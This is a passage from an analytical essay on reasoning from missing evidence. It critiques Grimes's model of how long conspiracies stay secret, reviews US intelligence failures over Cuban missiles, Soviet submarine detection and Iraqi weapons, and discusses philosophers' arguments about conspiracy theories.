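To estimate *p*, Grimes used three American scandals. In each case he assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, which gives a minimum leak rate of

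*p* = 1 − (1 − 0.693/*t*)^(1/*N*)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Secret | People counted | Years hidden | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's collection of internet data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

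He used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, to give plotters the benefit of the doubt. He then calculated how long some popular conspiracy theories, if true, would take to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

| Supposed plot | People counted | Years to a 95% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Faked Moon landings | 411,000 | 3.7 |
| Climate change hoax, climate scientists only | 29,083 | 26.8 |
| Climate change hoax, with scientific bodies | 405,000 | 3.7 |
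| Vaccine cover-up, two public health bodies only | 22,000 | 34.8 |
| Suppressed cancer cure | 714,000 | 3.2 |

Several of these results are close to three years because the yearly chance φ in the formula can't be more than 1, so no plot can reach 95% in less than 3.0 years, however many people are in it. Using the expected number of leaks per year, *N* × *p*, would remove this limit and give 1.8 years for the Moon landings. The limit also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weeks, and a plot by drug companies with 886,640 employees reaches 95% in 45 weeks. Using years would give about 160 weeks. The difference is negligible for groups of a few thousand people.

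### The error in the shrinking groups

Some plots need constant upkeep, so the number of people involved stays about the same. Others involve a single event, after which the people who know about it gradually die. For these, Grimes let *N* fall over time, either along a standard mortality curve or by half at fixed intervals. In one example, the plot began with 5,000 people, their number halved every ten years, and the leak rate was 5 in a million. The probability that the plot had been exposed rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell.

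The chance that a secret has leaked can't fall over time, because a secret that is out can't become secret again. Within days of the paper's publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared its falling curves to dead patients coming back to life. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, explains that the formula mistakenly calculated the risk at each date as if the group had always been as small as it was then.

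Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced *t*φ with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the yearly risks as the group shrinks. The curves now rise and then level off, at about 30% in the example above. The error hardly affects the results for the Moon landings and the other supposed plots, because those calculations assume a group of constant size or a very short time.

### Three examples

With the rate of 4.09 in a million, the formula gives the following results for three secrets of different sizes. The last column uses the FBI's rate instead.

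| People and time | Yearly chance of a leak, φ | Chance of exposure | Chance at the FBI's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for 5 years | 0.41% | 2% | 66% |
| 5,000 for 10 years | 2.0% | 18% | 99.9% |
| 9,000 for 30 years | 3.6% | 66% | Over 99.9% |

The last row roughly describes Bletchley Park, although that secret lasted about 35 years. The formula gives a secret of that size a one in three chance of lasting 30 years. Allowing for deaths lowers the chance of exposure only from 66% to 65%, assuming the staff were 25 years old on average. So Bletchley Park was somewhat lucky by this standard, but it doesn't refute the model.

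The Soviet biological weapons program is harder to reconcile with Grimes's rate of 4.09 leaks per million people per year. Perhaps 60,000 people worked in the program, and about 15 years passed before an insider described it to the West. At Grimes's rate, there was only about a 4% chance that the secret would last that long. His method for estimating *p* gives 2.2 leaks per million people per year for Bletchley Park and 0.8 for the Soviet program. Both are below the 4.09 he chose as the rate most favourable to plotters.

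### Who counts as being in on it?

The leak rate is only as accurate as the head counts used to estimate it. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, although he thought far fewer people knew about PRISM. For Tuskegee he used the modern number of officers in the whole Public Health Service. He overcounted deliberately, because a higher count lowers the estimated rate and so makes secrets look easier to keep. But he then counted everyone who worked for NASA in 1965 as a party to the Moon hoax, which makes a leak look more likely. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, objects that many people can work on a plot without knowing what it is for.

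Hagen (2022) suggests in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that a few hundred people might have been in a position to reveal a faked Moon landing. With 400 people and a rate of 4.09 in a million, the chance of exposure would take more than 1,800 years to reach 95%. But that rate is per employee, while the 400 are people who know the secret. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the rate per person who knew was about 409 in a million, and the chance of the Moon hoax being exposed would reach 95% in about 20 years.

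This also explains why critics disagree about whether the rate is too high or too low. Most of the people counted in the calculation had no secret to leak, so the rate seems too low to Robbins, who jokes that if people leaked so rarely, there would be no word for gossip.

Grimes replies that keeping the secret to a few people wouldn't work in science, because other researchers check published claims. This is a good reply to the claim that the climate isn't warming, since thousands of people can examine the data. It is weaker for a cancer cure that one company never publishes. Hagen points out that staff at rival companies would have nothing to check. The reply doesn't apply at all to a secret weapons laboratory. Grimes accepted in 2016 that in some political plots only the people who know about the deception should be counted.

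### What the three scandals measured

People had leaked some of these secrets years before they became scandals. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. Hagen argues that these disclosures did not establish the surveillance as a fact because Klein, Drake and Binney, unlike Edward Snowden, could not provide proof. The Tuskegee researchers published their findings in medical journals throughout the study. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the study before he succeeded. A group that included health service employees had also sent an editorial to two national newspapers, without result. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the public learned of the problem.

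So the three cases measure how long people took to accept that a secret was true, which can be much longer than the time to the first leak. Dentith adds that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were people who came across wrongdoing and objected to it, not plotters who lost their nerve. Hagen partly defends Grimes on this point, since all three worked for the institutions they exposed. But the number of employees who might come across a secret depends on how an institution is organised as well as on its size.

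"Someone would have talked" is therefore a weaker argument than it seems, because someone may have talked without being believed. But famous events also attract false confessions, so a confession without proof may be weak evidence, only slightly more likely if there was a plot than if there wasn't. Hagen lists several apparent confessions to a part in the Kennedy assassination, and many more that are clearly dubious.

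People can also disagree about how long a secret was kept. Grimes counted the Tuskegee secret from 1947, arguing that the study became unethical once penicillin was known to cure syphilis. Hagen counts from 1932, because the doctors were deceiving the men from the beginning. The earlier date is better for measuring secrecy. It lowers the Tuskegee rate to 2.6 in a million, which reduces the chance that a secret shared by 9,000 people is exposed within 30 years from 66% to about 50%.

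### Do exposed secrets give the wrong rate?

All three scandals came out, so we can't use them to learn about plots that stayed secret. Grimes accepted that this might make his leak rate too high, but thought that his high estimates of how many people were involved more than offset any such error.

Research on price-fixing cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, shows what we can and can't learn from exposed cases. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us...*, prove that if every cartel has the same yearly chances of collapse and discovery, discovered cartels last as long on average as all cartels do. The result assumes that cartels have been forming at a steady rate for a very long time, so it doesn't help much with a small number of recent state programs, many of which may still be secret. When they let cartels differ,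 they find a modest bias. They estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered, or both.

Even good data on how long cartels last don't show how many escape detection. Earlier studies had found a rate of about 15% a year, which many economists took to be the chance that a cartel is caught. Harrington and Wei show that it is the chance that a cartel ends for any reason. *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013) instead used ecologists' method for estimating the size of animal populations, and found that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the firms that join cartels.

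### Leaks that depend on one another

In Grimes's model, a secret that has lasted 30 years is as likely to leak next year as it was in its first year. But real groups differ in discipline. Suppose half of all secret programs with 9,000 people have a leak rate ten times lower than 4.09 in a million, and half have one ten times higher. Nearly all of the second kind would leak within 30 years. About 90% of the first kind would still be secret, and each would have only about a 0.4% chance of leaking the next year, compared with 3.6% in Grimes's model. As in Warren's case, silence makes it more likely that a group is the more disciplined kind.

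The rate can also change within a single program. Robbins points out that some secrets matter less as time passes, and that people sometimes leave revealing papers when they die. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a mathematical model of concealment in Britain's health service, also multiplies each member's chance of staying silent, but that chance depends on what the member stands to lose. An amnesty reduces what a member would lose by confessing, so it makes disclosure more likely. The model also implies that rational plotters recruit only as many people as they need, since each extra member adds risk without making success more certain.

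### Using the calculation anyway

The number of people and the length of time still matter. Hagen, the model's most thorough critic, agrees that a larger plot is more likely to come out, all else being equal. The formula is most useful for comparing versions of the same secret. If a government doubles the number of people who know about a project without changing how it chooses or supervises them, it roughly doubles the yearly risk of a leak, whatever the rate is. The argument is weak for small groups, as Ross notes. Ten people keeping a secret for 50 years have a 0.2% chance of exposure at Grimes's rate and about 11.5% at the FBI's.

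The formula also doesn't cover what a rival might learn. In Grimes's model, John Cairncross's leak to Moscow would have ended Bletchley Park's secret, but a spy tells only one audience, which usually keeps quiet. To estimate the chance that a foreign service knows about a program, we would need to combine a separate rate for recruiting spies with the chance of discovery from outside.

The exact percentages are unreliable for a disciplined state program. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that a suspected program of 5,000 people exists and has run for ten years. If its staff leak as rarely as those of the Soviet biological weapons program seem to have done, public silence lowers the probability only to about 9.6%. If they leak as often as Grimes's figures for the FBI imply, it falls to about 0.01%. The analyst would have to find out what kind of organisation it was, and how many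 of the 5,000 could prove what they were working on, before treating the silence as strong evidence against the program.

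## What went wrong when intelligence services reasoned from missing evidence?

Intelligence services have both underestimated and overestimated their adversaries when evidence was missing. In September 1962 American analysts had no reliable sign of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and in 1990 they had found no organised nuclear weapons program in Iraq. Both times they underestimated what was there. In 1976 a panel of outside experts suspected that the Soviet Union had a submarine detector nobody had seen, and in 2002 analysts were sure that Iraq was hiding weapons it didn't have.

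| Case | What analysts saw | What was missing | How they explained the gap | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | A steep rise in Soviet arms deliveries | Reliable signs of long-range missiles | Moscow would not take such a risk | Moscow was sending them |
| Soviet submarine detection, 1976 | Heavy spending on research | A working system | The Soviets might have one already | No such system has come to light |
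| Iraq, 1990 | Signs that Iraq wanted a bomb | A formal, coordinated program | Iraq was most of a decade from a bomb | The program was large and advanced |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Suspicious purchases and obstruction | The weapons themselves | Iraq was good at hiding them | Iraq had no nuclear program and no significant stockpiles |

### Cuba, September 1962

On 19 September 1962 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of why the Soviet Union was sending so many weapons to Cuba. They judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They thought it unlikely that Moscow would send nuclear missiles able to reach the United States, because this would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October an American spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba.

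Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA board responsible for the estimate, insisted in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the analysts had not ignored evidence, because they had hardly any. The CIA's inspector general later went through the reports from Cuba and listed eight that might have referred to long-range missiles. Kent thought that at most three of them should have made anyone stop and think, and none of those three arrived before the agencies finished the estimate. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown that observers on the ground were wrong, so another alarming report was weak evidence.

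The lack of evidence also meant little. Cameras could not photograph a decision made in Moscow, and they could capture very little of a missile in a ship's hold. If the analysts had a 20% chance of noticing the missiles by 19 September, seeing none would have lowered a prior of 10% only to about 8%. Their low estimate came almost entirely from the prior, which they based on how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises. They also expected the Soviets to know how strongly Americans would react.

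The analysts were right about the American reaction but wrong to assume that Moscow foresaw it. Kent suspected that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had seen the United States accept setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos and concluded that it was going soft. They missed the decision, he wrote, "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He took some comfort from the Soviets backing down, which showed that they had misjudged the Americans.

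Kent judged the estimate too leniently. Leaders blunder, so a prior for what a government will do should include the chance that the government is misinformed. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Smith (2007) similarly concludes from Kent's article that knowing about mental traps is not enough to avoid them.

The agencies could also have treated "unlikely" as a reason to look harder. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* mentions that top officials realised the Soviets might be able to shield developments in Cuba from detection once their new anti-aircraft missiles were working. September was therefore the time to look, before the chance of detection fell. Kent objected to "worst case" estimates because readers either stop listening to them or panic. That is a good reason not to overstate a threat's probability, but an analyst who calls a threat improbable can still ask for more photographs.

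### Team B and the submarine detector

In 1976 the director of the CIA let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, reassess the secret evidence on Soviet nuclear strategy. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel, and its organisers deliberately chose members who took a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the CIA's analysts did.

One of the panel's subjects was how well the Soviets could find American submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Navies usually listen for submarines, but Soviet scientists were also working on non-acoustic methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic effects or its wake. The official estimate was that the Soviets had little chance of finding and tracking the submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

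Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) called the absence of a deployed non-acoustic system "difficult to understand", given how much the Soviets had spent. The panel suggested that they might already have deployed some and would deploy more in the next few years.

The spending was a fair reason for a higher prior. Team B also had reason to think that a system could escape notice, because American scientists had done little research of this kind and might not recognise one. But, as in Warren's case, this could only make the lack of evidence uninformative, not turn it into evidence that a system existed. Team B instead explained the lack of evidence by supposing that a system existed. A simpler explanation was that finding submarines without using sound is very hard, and expensive research on hard problems often fails.

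No Soviet system that could track American missile submarines across the open ocean has come to light since. Team B had a better case when it complained that the official estimate was too confident about the next ten years, given how little the estimate's writers knew about the research. A Senate committee's review, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, accepted some of the panel's criticisms, especially on technical questions, but found that the panel's members represented only one segment of opinion. A member who expected Soviet projects to fail might have raised the simpler explanation.

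### Iraq before and after the 1991 surprise

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, they based this estimate on not having detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. (President George W. Bush set up the commission to find out why the agencies were later so wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, or WMD.) After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium at once and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

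The analysts had overrated their chances of detecting such a program, and they were right to correct this. Suppose they started with a 50% probability that a program was active. If they thought they would notice an active program 90% of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability to 9%. If they thought they would notice it only 30% of the time, finding nothing would lower it to 41%. So learning that they were likely to miss a program could justify moving most of the way back to 50%, but not above it.

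They also needed to revise the detection probability as conditions changed. American bombing had largely destroyed Iraq's main nuclear facilities, and United Nations inspectors worked inside the country from 1991 to 1998. A program like the one Iraq had hidden in the 1980s would have been much harder to hide in the 1990s, but the analysts still thought of Iraq as a country that had fooled them. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure for the US government, calls this overlearning in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He quotes a CIA memo that treated "years of fruitless searches" for biological weapons plants as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

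Iraq's behavior gave good reason for suspicion. In 1991 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ordered officials to move incriminating nuclear documents and equipment out of the inspectors' reach. Iraq admitted to its enrichment work only after inspectors confronted it with evidence. In 1995 Kamel defected and told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological weapons and that the programs were moribund. Documents that inspectors obtained after his defection forced Iraq to disclose much more.

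A CIA review quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) found that most of what Iraq was saying about its weapons was true by the end of 1995, and that analysts hadn't spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed, because it had a long history of deception and its outward behaviour changed only slightly. Jervis adds that analysts paid surprisingly little attention to Kamel's testimony, and that many people outside government believed he had said the weapons programs were continuing.

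In 1997 the agencies still had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, but said they couldn't tell whether it had already started. The inspectors left in 1998, and at the end of 2000 the analysts still saw no major steps towards a bomb.

### Aluminium tubes and a "cover story"

In March 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The WMD Commission reports that during 2002 analysts also worried that they might face another surprise like the one in 1991. That October the agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. They also believed that it had biological weapons, mobile laboratories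 for making them, and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. According to the CIA, separate military and CIA teams searched for the weapons but were poorly coordinated, and in May Washington created a single search organisation, the Iraq Survey Group. The group concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991. It found no biological weapons stockpiles, no mobile laboratories and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. About the only thing the agencies had got right was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

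The dispute over the tubes shows how the analysts dealt with evidence against their theory. Iraq said the tubes were for artillery rockets. They had exactly the same dimensions as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and were made of the same material. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and probably were for rockets. CIA analysts argued that the tubes *could* work in centrifuges, and described the rocket explanation as a likely Iraqi "cover story".

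Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether that was true or a cover story, so its statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was not evidence for centrifuges. Its use of front companies to buy the tubes was also weak evidence. UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for rockets too, as the Department of Energy pointed out, and Jervis notes that it used front companies even to buy permitted goods. The matching dimensions favoured rockets, because if the tubes were for centrifuges, the match would have been a coincidence or a very elaborate disguise.

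The CIA did have some evidence for its view. The tubes were expensive, and Iraq had asked for greater precision than rockets seemed to need. Army specialists in conventional weapons also thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, though they had apparently overlooked the Italian rocket that the Iraqis had copied. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group learned that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly to make the rockets more accurate and partly to look effective to a demanding boss.

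"Denial and deception", the intelligence term for hiding true signs and planting false ones, gave analysts an explanation for almost anything that didn't fit their theory. A defector code-named Curveball, whose stories later turned out to be invented, told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. When satellite or aerial photographs seemed to contradict one of his main claims, analysts dismissed them as Iraqi trickery. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts studying Iraq's aluminum tubes had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved". Such a theory is self-sealing because analysts can treat both missing and contrary evidence as proof that the enemy is good at hiding and lying.

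Curveball's stories also seemed to have more support than they did. Intelligence officers gave analysts only vague descriptions of their sources, and could describe the same person differently in different reports, so analysts overestimated how many sources they had. Under Bayes' rule, one report with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises a prior of 10% to 36%, but someone who mistakes it for three independent reports will multiply by 5 three times and reach 93%. Some officers also thought the best way to check Curveball's information was to see whether it fitted the analysts' other evidence. This check was circular, because the analysts trusted him partly because he fitted what they already believed.

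### Signs that nobody looked for

Deception could explain why analysts saw so little, but they could have tested that hypothesis. Jervis suggests asking what Iraq would have had to do if it had active programs. Trucks that make biological weapons should have safety equipment, for example, and nobody reported any. Analysts treated Iraqi code words as a sign of biological weapons work, but seem to have missed that Iraq didn't use code words when buying equipment that could make such weapons.

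American intelligence also made a major effort to question Iraqi scientists around the world, even inside Iraq. This effort produced little sign of weapons, and the October estimate didn't discuss that result. The scientists might have been lying, or a separate network they knew nothing about might have been running the programs. The analysts should have stated each of these auxiliary hypotheses and given it a probability.

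Intelligence services had less negative evidence about Iraq's weapons than they might have had, because few people were collecting it. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about these weapons. Jervis thinks the officers were unlikely to ask a well-placed source what he had *not* seen, or to report to headquarters that a source knew of no weapons. British intelligence had been more careful in the Second World War. When it heard rumours of a new German weapon, it worded its questions neutrally to avoid revealing what it expected to find.

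### What the inspections should have changed

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and worked there until March 2003. They found none of the stockpiles or weapons factories that the agencies had described. How strongly this counted against the October estimate depends on how likely the inspectors were to find something if the estimate was right.

| Chance that inspectors would have found something by March 2003 | Probability afterwards, from a 90% prior | Probability afterwards, from a 70% prior |
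|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 10% |

The Butler review, an official British inquiry, gives some idea of which row to use. According to Jervis, it found that the inspectors had time to follow up only half of the leads Britain gave them. Suppose Iraq had a single weapons site, one of Britain's leads pointed to it, and inspectors had an 80% chance of recognising it if they went there. They would then have had a 40% chance of finding it.

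But the agencies had described a large effort with several kinds of weapons. If four of the leads pointed to real sites, the chance of missing all four would be 0.6^4, or 13%. Allowing a 20% chance that Iraq had a way to defeat every search, such as advance warning of each visit, raises the chance of missing all four to 30%. Finding nothing would then lower a 90% prior to 73% and a 70% prior to 41%.

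So someone who was almost certain in October could still have thought in March that Iraq was probably armed, but should have been much less sure. The inspections had also weakened specific evidence for the weapons programs. Inspectors saw Iraq using the aluminium tubes as rocket parts, which undermined the main argument for a nuclear program. They found nothing at a site that was supposed to be central to the biological weapons program, which was a reason to doubt whoever had described the site.

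The agencies should also have changed their view of which weapons Iraq might still have. Inspectors could easily have missed a few old shells in a warehouse, but they were more likely to find hundreds of tonnes of chemical weapons and the factories to make more. As the search went on without success, a small leftover stock, which was a much weaker reason to go to war, became more probable relative to the large, growing arsenal the agencies had described.

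The American and British intelligence services didn't reassess anything during these months. The Butler review called the lack of interest in the inspectors' results "odd". Jervis suspects that analysts saw that war was coming and stopped examining the evidence carefully. When one intelligence officer questioned whether a speech to the UN should use Curveball's claims, his boss replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

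### Rumsfeld's remark

Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, was asked about the evidence on Iraq at a NATO press conference in June 2002, nine months before the invasion. Brown and Key recount that he said a lack of evidence for something "does not mean that you have evidence that it doesn't exist". He also liked the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

Whether Rumsfeld was right depends, under the likelihood rule, on how hard and how well anyone had looked. In June 2002 he had a reasonable case. The inspectors had been gone for more than three years, and nobody had properly replaced them as a source of information. Britain had only five human sources on Iraq's weapons, and none claimed to have seen the programs firsthand. With so few observers, finding no weapons was weak evidence that they didn't exist. Jervis gives Rumsfeld's view some support by pointing out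 that Albania had a chemical weapons program that nobody detected.

But the remark was no reason to think the weapons existed. Jervis argues that if missing evidence never counted, we would have to suspect every country that couldn't prove its innocence, and it isn't clear what such a proof would look like. The remark was also much less true by March 2003, after inspectors had spent months searching where American and British intelligence had told them to look.

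### Why an unarmed Iraq acted as if it had weapons

Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was the strongest argument against treating the lack of evidence as a sign that it had no weapons. A government with nothing to hide should have let the inspectors see everything, especially when the alternative was an invasion.

But Saddam Hussein had other things to hide. He feared that unlimited inspections would help the United States locate and kill him. His government resisted private interviews with scientists because it considered any such meeting with foreigners a security threat. It withheld records of chemical attacks on Iran in the 1980s because it feared lawsuits. Some anthrax remained unaccounted for because the scientists had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid to tell him.

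Saddam also wanted Iran and his opponents at home to think he might still have such weapons, but he wanted to show the UN that he didn't so it would lift sanctions. He never found a way to do both. Only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons and stop nuclear work, so even a spy high in the government might have reported that the weapons or nuclear program still existed.

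By late 2002 Saddam Hussein had persuaded himself that the United States wouldn't attack. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that he misread American intentions partly because he greatly overestimated the CIA's ability to spy. He may have assumed the agency already knew he had no weapons of mass destruction.

The analysts therefore misjudged how likely an unarmed Iraq was to obstruct inspectors. Suppose that an armed Iraq would obstruct them 95% of the time. If an unarmed Iraq would do so only 10% of the time, obstruction raises the probability that Iraq is armed from 50% to 90%. If an unarmed dictatorship this secretive and frightened would do so half the time, obstruction raises it only to 66%. In a January 2006 review quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*, the CIA similarly wrote that analysts had concentrated on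 the hunt for weapons and thought too little about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would most want to protect.

### Was the method broken?

Jervis thinks the analysts' main conclusion was reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden a nuclear program, and had the money and experts to start again. Intelligence services in other countries, including some that opposed the war, also believed Iraq had active programs. Nobody inside or outside government had suggested anything close to the truth, and if someone had, it would have sounded less likely than the accepted story. In his view, a responsible analyst in 2002 should have said that Iraq *probably* had active programs and small stockpiles, but that this conclusion had little direct evidence behind it and relied heavily on Iraq's past. Better methods would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it.

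The official inquiries were harsher. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee blamed "groupthink" and said the available intelligence didn't support many of the agencies' conclusions. It also found that analysts had built one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. The WMD Commission agreed with Jervis that suspecting Iraq was reasonable, but said the suspicion had grown so strong that analysts wanted proof that Iraq *didn't* have weapons. Silberman told Voice of America (2005) that the agencies should have admitted how little evidence they had. Another review, *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), concluded that only fundamental changes would improve intelligence.

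Many people blamed political pressure instead. The WMD Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. It concluded that they had believed what they told the president and "were simply wrong". Jervis mostly agrees, and points out that the same agencies resisted strong pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. But he thinks the political climate encouraged too much certainty and probably explains why nobody reassessed the evidence during the inspections.

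Jervis accuses the Senate committee of hindsight. He doubts that it would have criticised the analysts' reasoning in the same way if troops had found the weapons. He is probably right, but if analysts would have counted almost anything Iraq did as a sign of guilt, their method was faulty whether or not Iraq had the weapons.

His defence works better for October 2002 than for March 2003. In October, analysts had a strong prior and few observers on the ground, so "probably" was a fair conclusion. By March they had months of failed searches and good reason to doubt the evidence from the tubes, but they hadn't changed their minds at all. Jervis himself criticises this, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the main fault was overconfidence, because an overconfident analyst can still learn from new evidence.

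It is also hard to know whether better methods would have changed the October conclusion. Jervis thinks they would not have, given the evidence the agencies had, but by his own account the agencies rarely asked for negative reports or passed them on. If CIA officers had systematically recorded every well-placed Iraqi who knew of no weapons, the estimate might have been quite different.

Jervis also warns against learning only from failures, since we can't tell which habits cause them without looking at successes too. Analysts have surely trusted a plausible story and ignored missing evidence many times when the story was true, but those cases don't get investigated.

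## Is there anything wrong with conspiracy theories as such?

In the neutral sense of the term, the American belief in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction was a conspiracy theory. So was the suspicion in 1972 that President Nixon's staff were behind the Watergate burglary. The first was false and the second was true, so calling a claim a conspiracy theory doesn't settle whether it is right. Philosophers disagree about whether the label should count against a claim at all. Much of their argument concerns the habit of explaining away missing evidence by saying that the plotters have hidden it.

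### Popper's target and Pigden's reply

The philosopher Karl Popper started the dispute in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, which attributes whatever happens to "direct design by some powerful individuals or groups". He thought this view was a leftover from religion, with powerful men taking the place of Homer's scheming gods. Popper accepted that people often conspire, but said they rarely achieve what they set out to do.

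Pigden (1995) replied in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* that hardly anyone holds the theory Popper refuted. That theory implies that plots explain everything and always succeed, but someone can suspect a particular plot without believing either claim. Even paranoid politicians try to foil their enemies' plots, so they must think plots can fail. Saying that history is mostly a series of cock-ups doesn't help the case against conspiracy theories either, because a cock-up is a plan that went wrong, and the plan may have been secret.

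Pigden also denied that successful plots are rare. Every coup requires a conspiracy, and some coups succeed. In 1688 William of Orange assembled an invasion force without revealing his real aim, and leading officers of King James II of England had agreed beforehand to desert to William. Failed plots can matter too. The 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed, but it led to the break-up of the Soviet Union, which the plotters had wanted to save.

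Popper was mainly criticising a way of doing social science, and his argument gives no reason to reject a theory about a particular plot. But officials have found the general suspicion of conspiracy theories useful. At a 1986 trial in Australia, a lawyer suggested to Sir Robert Armstrong, Britain's cabinet secretary, that the government had deliberately let a friendly author publish a book about a suspected Soviet agent. Armstrong called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and said it was untrue. Pigden thinks the lawyer was probably right.

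### Keeley's widening circle

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody is ever justified in believing a report of a miracle. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) looked for a similar argument against conspiracy theories and concluded that there isn't one, because people were justified in believing in Watergate. But he identified a fault that some theories develop over time.

Keeley's main example is the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995, which killed 168 people. Police stopped Timothy McVeigh soon afterwards for driving without number plates, and a jury later convicted him. Doubters collected what Keeley calls errant data, reports that the accepted account leaves out or that seem to contradict it. Some early news stories said that the ATF, a federal agency with an office in the building, had received a warning. Doubters also found it odd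 that a man who could plan such an attack would flee in a car that was bound to attract the police. According to one popular theory, the ATF had been watching the bombers, bungled a plan to arrest them at the last moment, and framed McVeigh to hide its failure.

The theory looks impressive because it explains the errant data as well as everything the official account explains. Keeley thinks this does little to recommend it, because some of the data will be false. Witnesses misremember, and reporters make mistakes in the first hours of a crisis. He unintentionally gives an example when he repeats the claim that no ATF employees were in the building. The blast trapped an ATF agent, Luke Franey, on the ninth floor, so it counts against a theory if it explains why the ATF stayed away.

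Keeley disagrees with the common criticism that conspiracy theories are flawed because no evidence could ever refute them. Someone investigating a plot has to worry that the plotters are trying to avoid detection, which physicists don't have to worry about with neutrinos, even though neutrinos are also hard to detect. Nixon misled investigators, as did Oliver North, a White House aide involved in the secret arms sales to Iran in the 1980s, so anyone who had dropped their suspicions at the first contrary evidence would have given up too early.

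Keeley goes too far, however, when he says that missing and contrary evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" such theories. If plotters would hide their traces, finding none may not be evidence either way, but treating the lack of traces as support repeats Earl Warren's mistake about sabotage in California.

Keeley thinks the real fault is that believers have to assume that more and more people are lying. At first the Oklahoma City theory required only a few dishonest ATF agents. Then the FBI investigated and reported no ATF plot, so believers had to include the FBI. Journalists should have come across the story as well, so believers had to assume that some of them were keeping quiet. But people depend on institutions like these for most of what they know. Hardly anyone has personally checked that gold is an element. Someone who believes that the police, the press and the courts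 would all lie about a bombing has little reason to trust the news reports that made the theory attractive. Keeley's most extreme example is Holocaust denial. Plotters who could fake the evidence for six million deaths could fake anything, so a consistent denier would have to doubt that the Second World War took place.

Keeley doesn't say exactly when to give up on a theory, only that at some point it requires "more skepticism than we can stomach".

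The argument is strongest against plots that many independent people have investigated, and much weaker against small secrets that few outsiders could have discovered. In 1980, someone could have suspected that GCHQ had invented a new kind of cipher without accusing any journalist of lying, because no journalist was in a position to know. The philosopher Lee Basham adds that officials can help conceal a plot without joining it, by not looking into something embarrassing. Keeley's claim that no explosive secret can last long in a modern bureaucracy is also hard to reconcile with how long Bletchley Park's work stayed secret.

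### What Watergate shows

Philosophers on both sides use Watergate as an example. Early on 17 June 1972, a security guard at the Watergate complex in Washington noticed tape over a door lock, and police arrested five men in the offices of the Democratic Party. The White House dismissed the affair as a "third-rate burglary", and Nixon won re-election that November.

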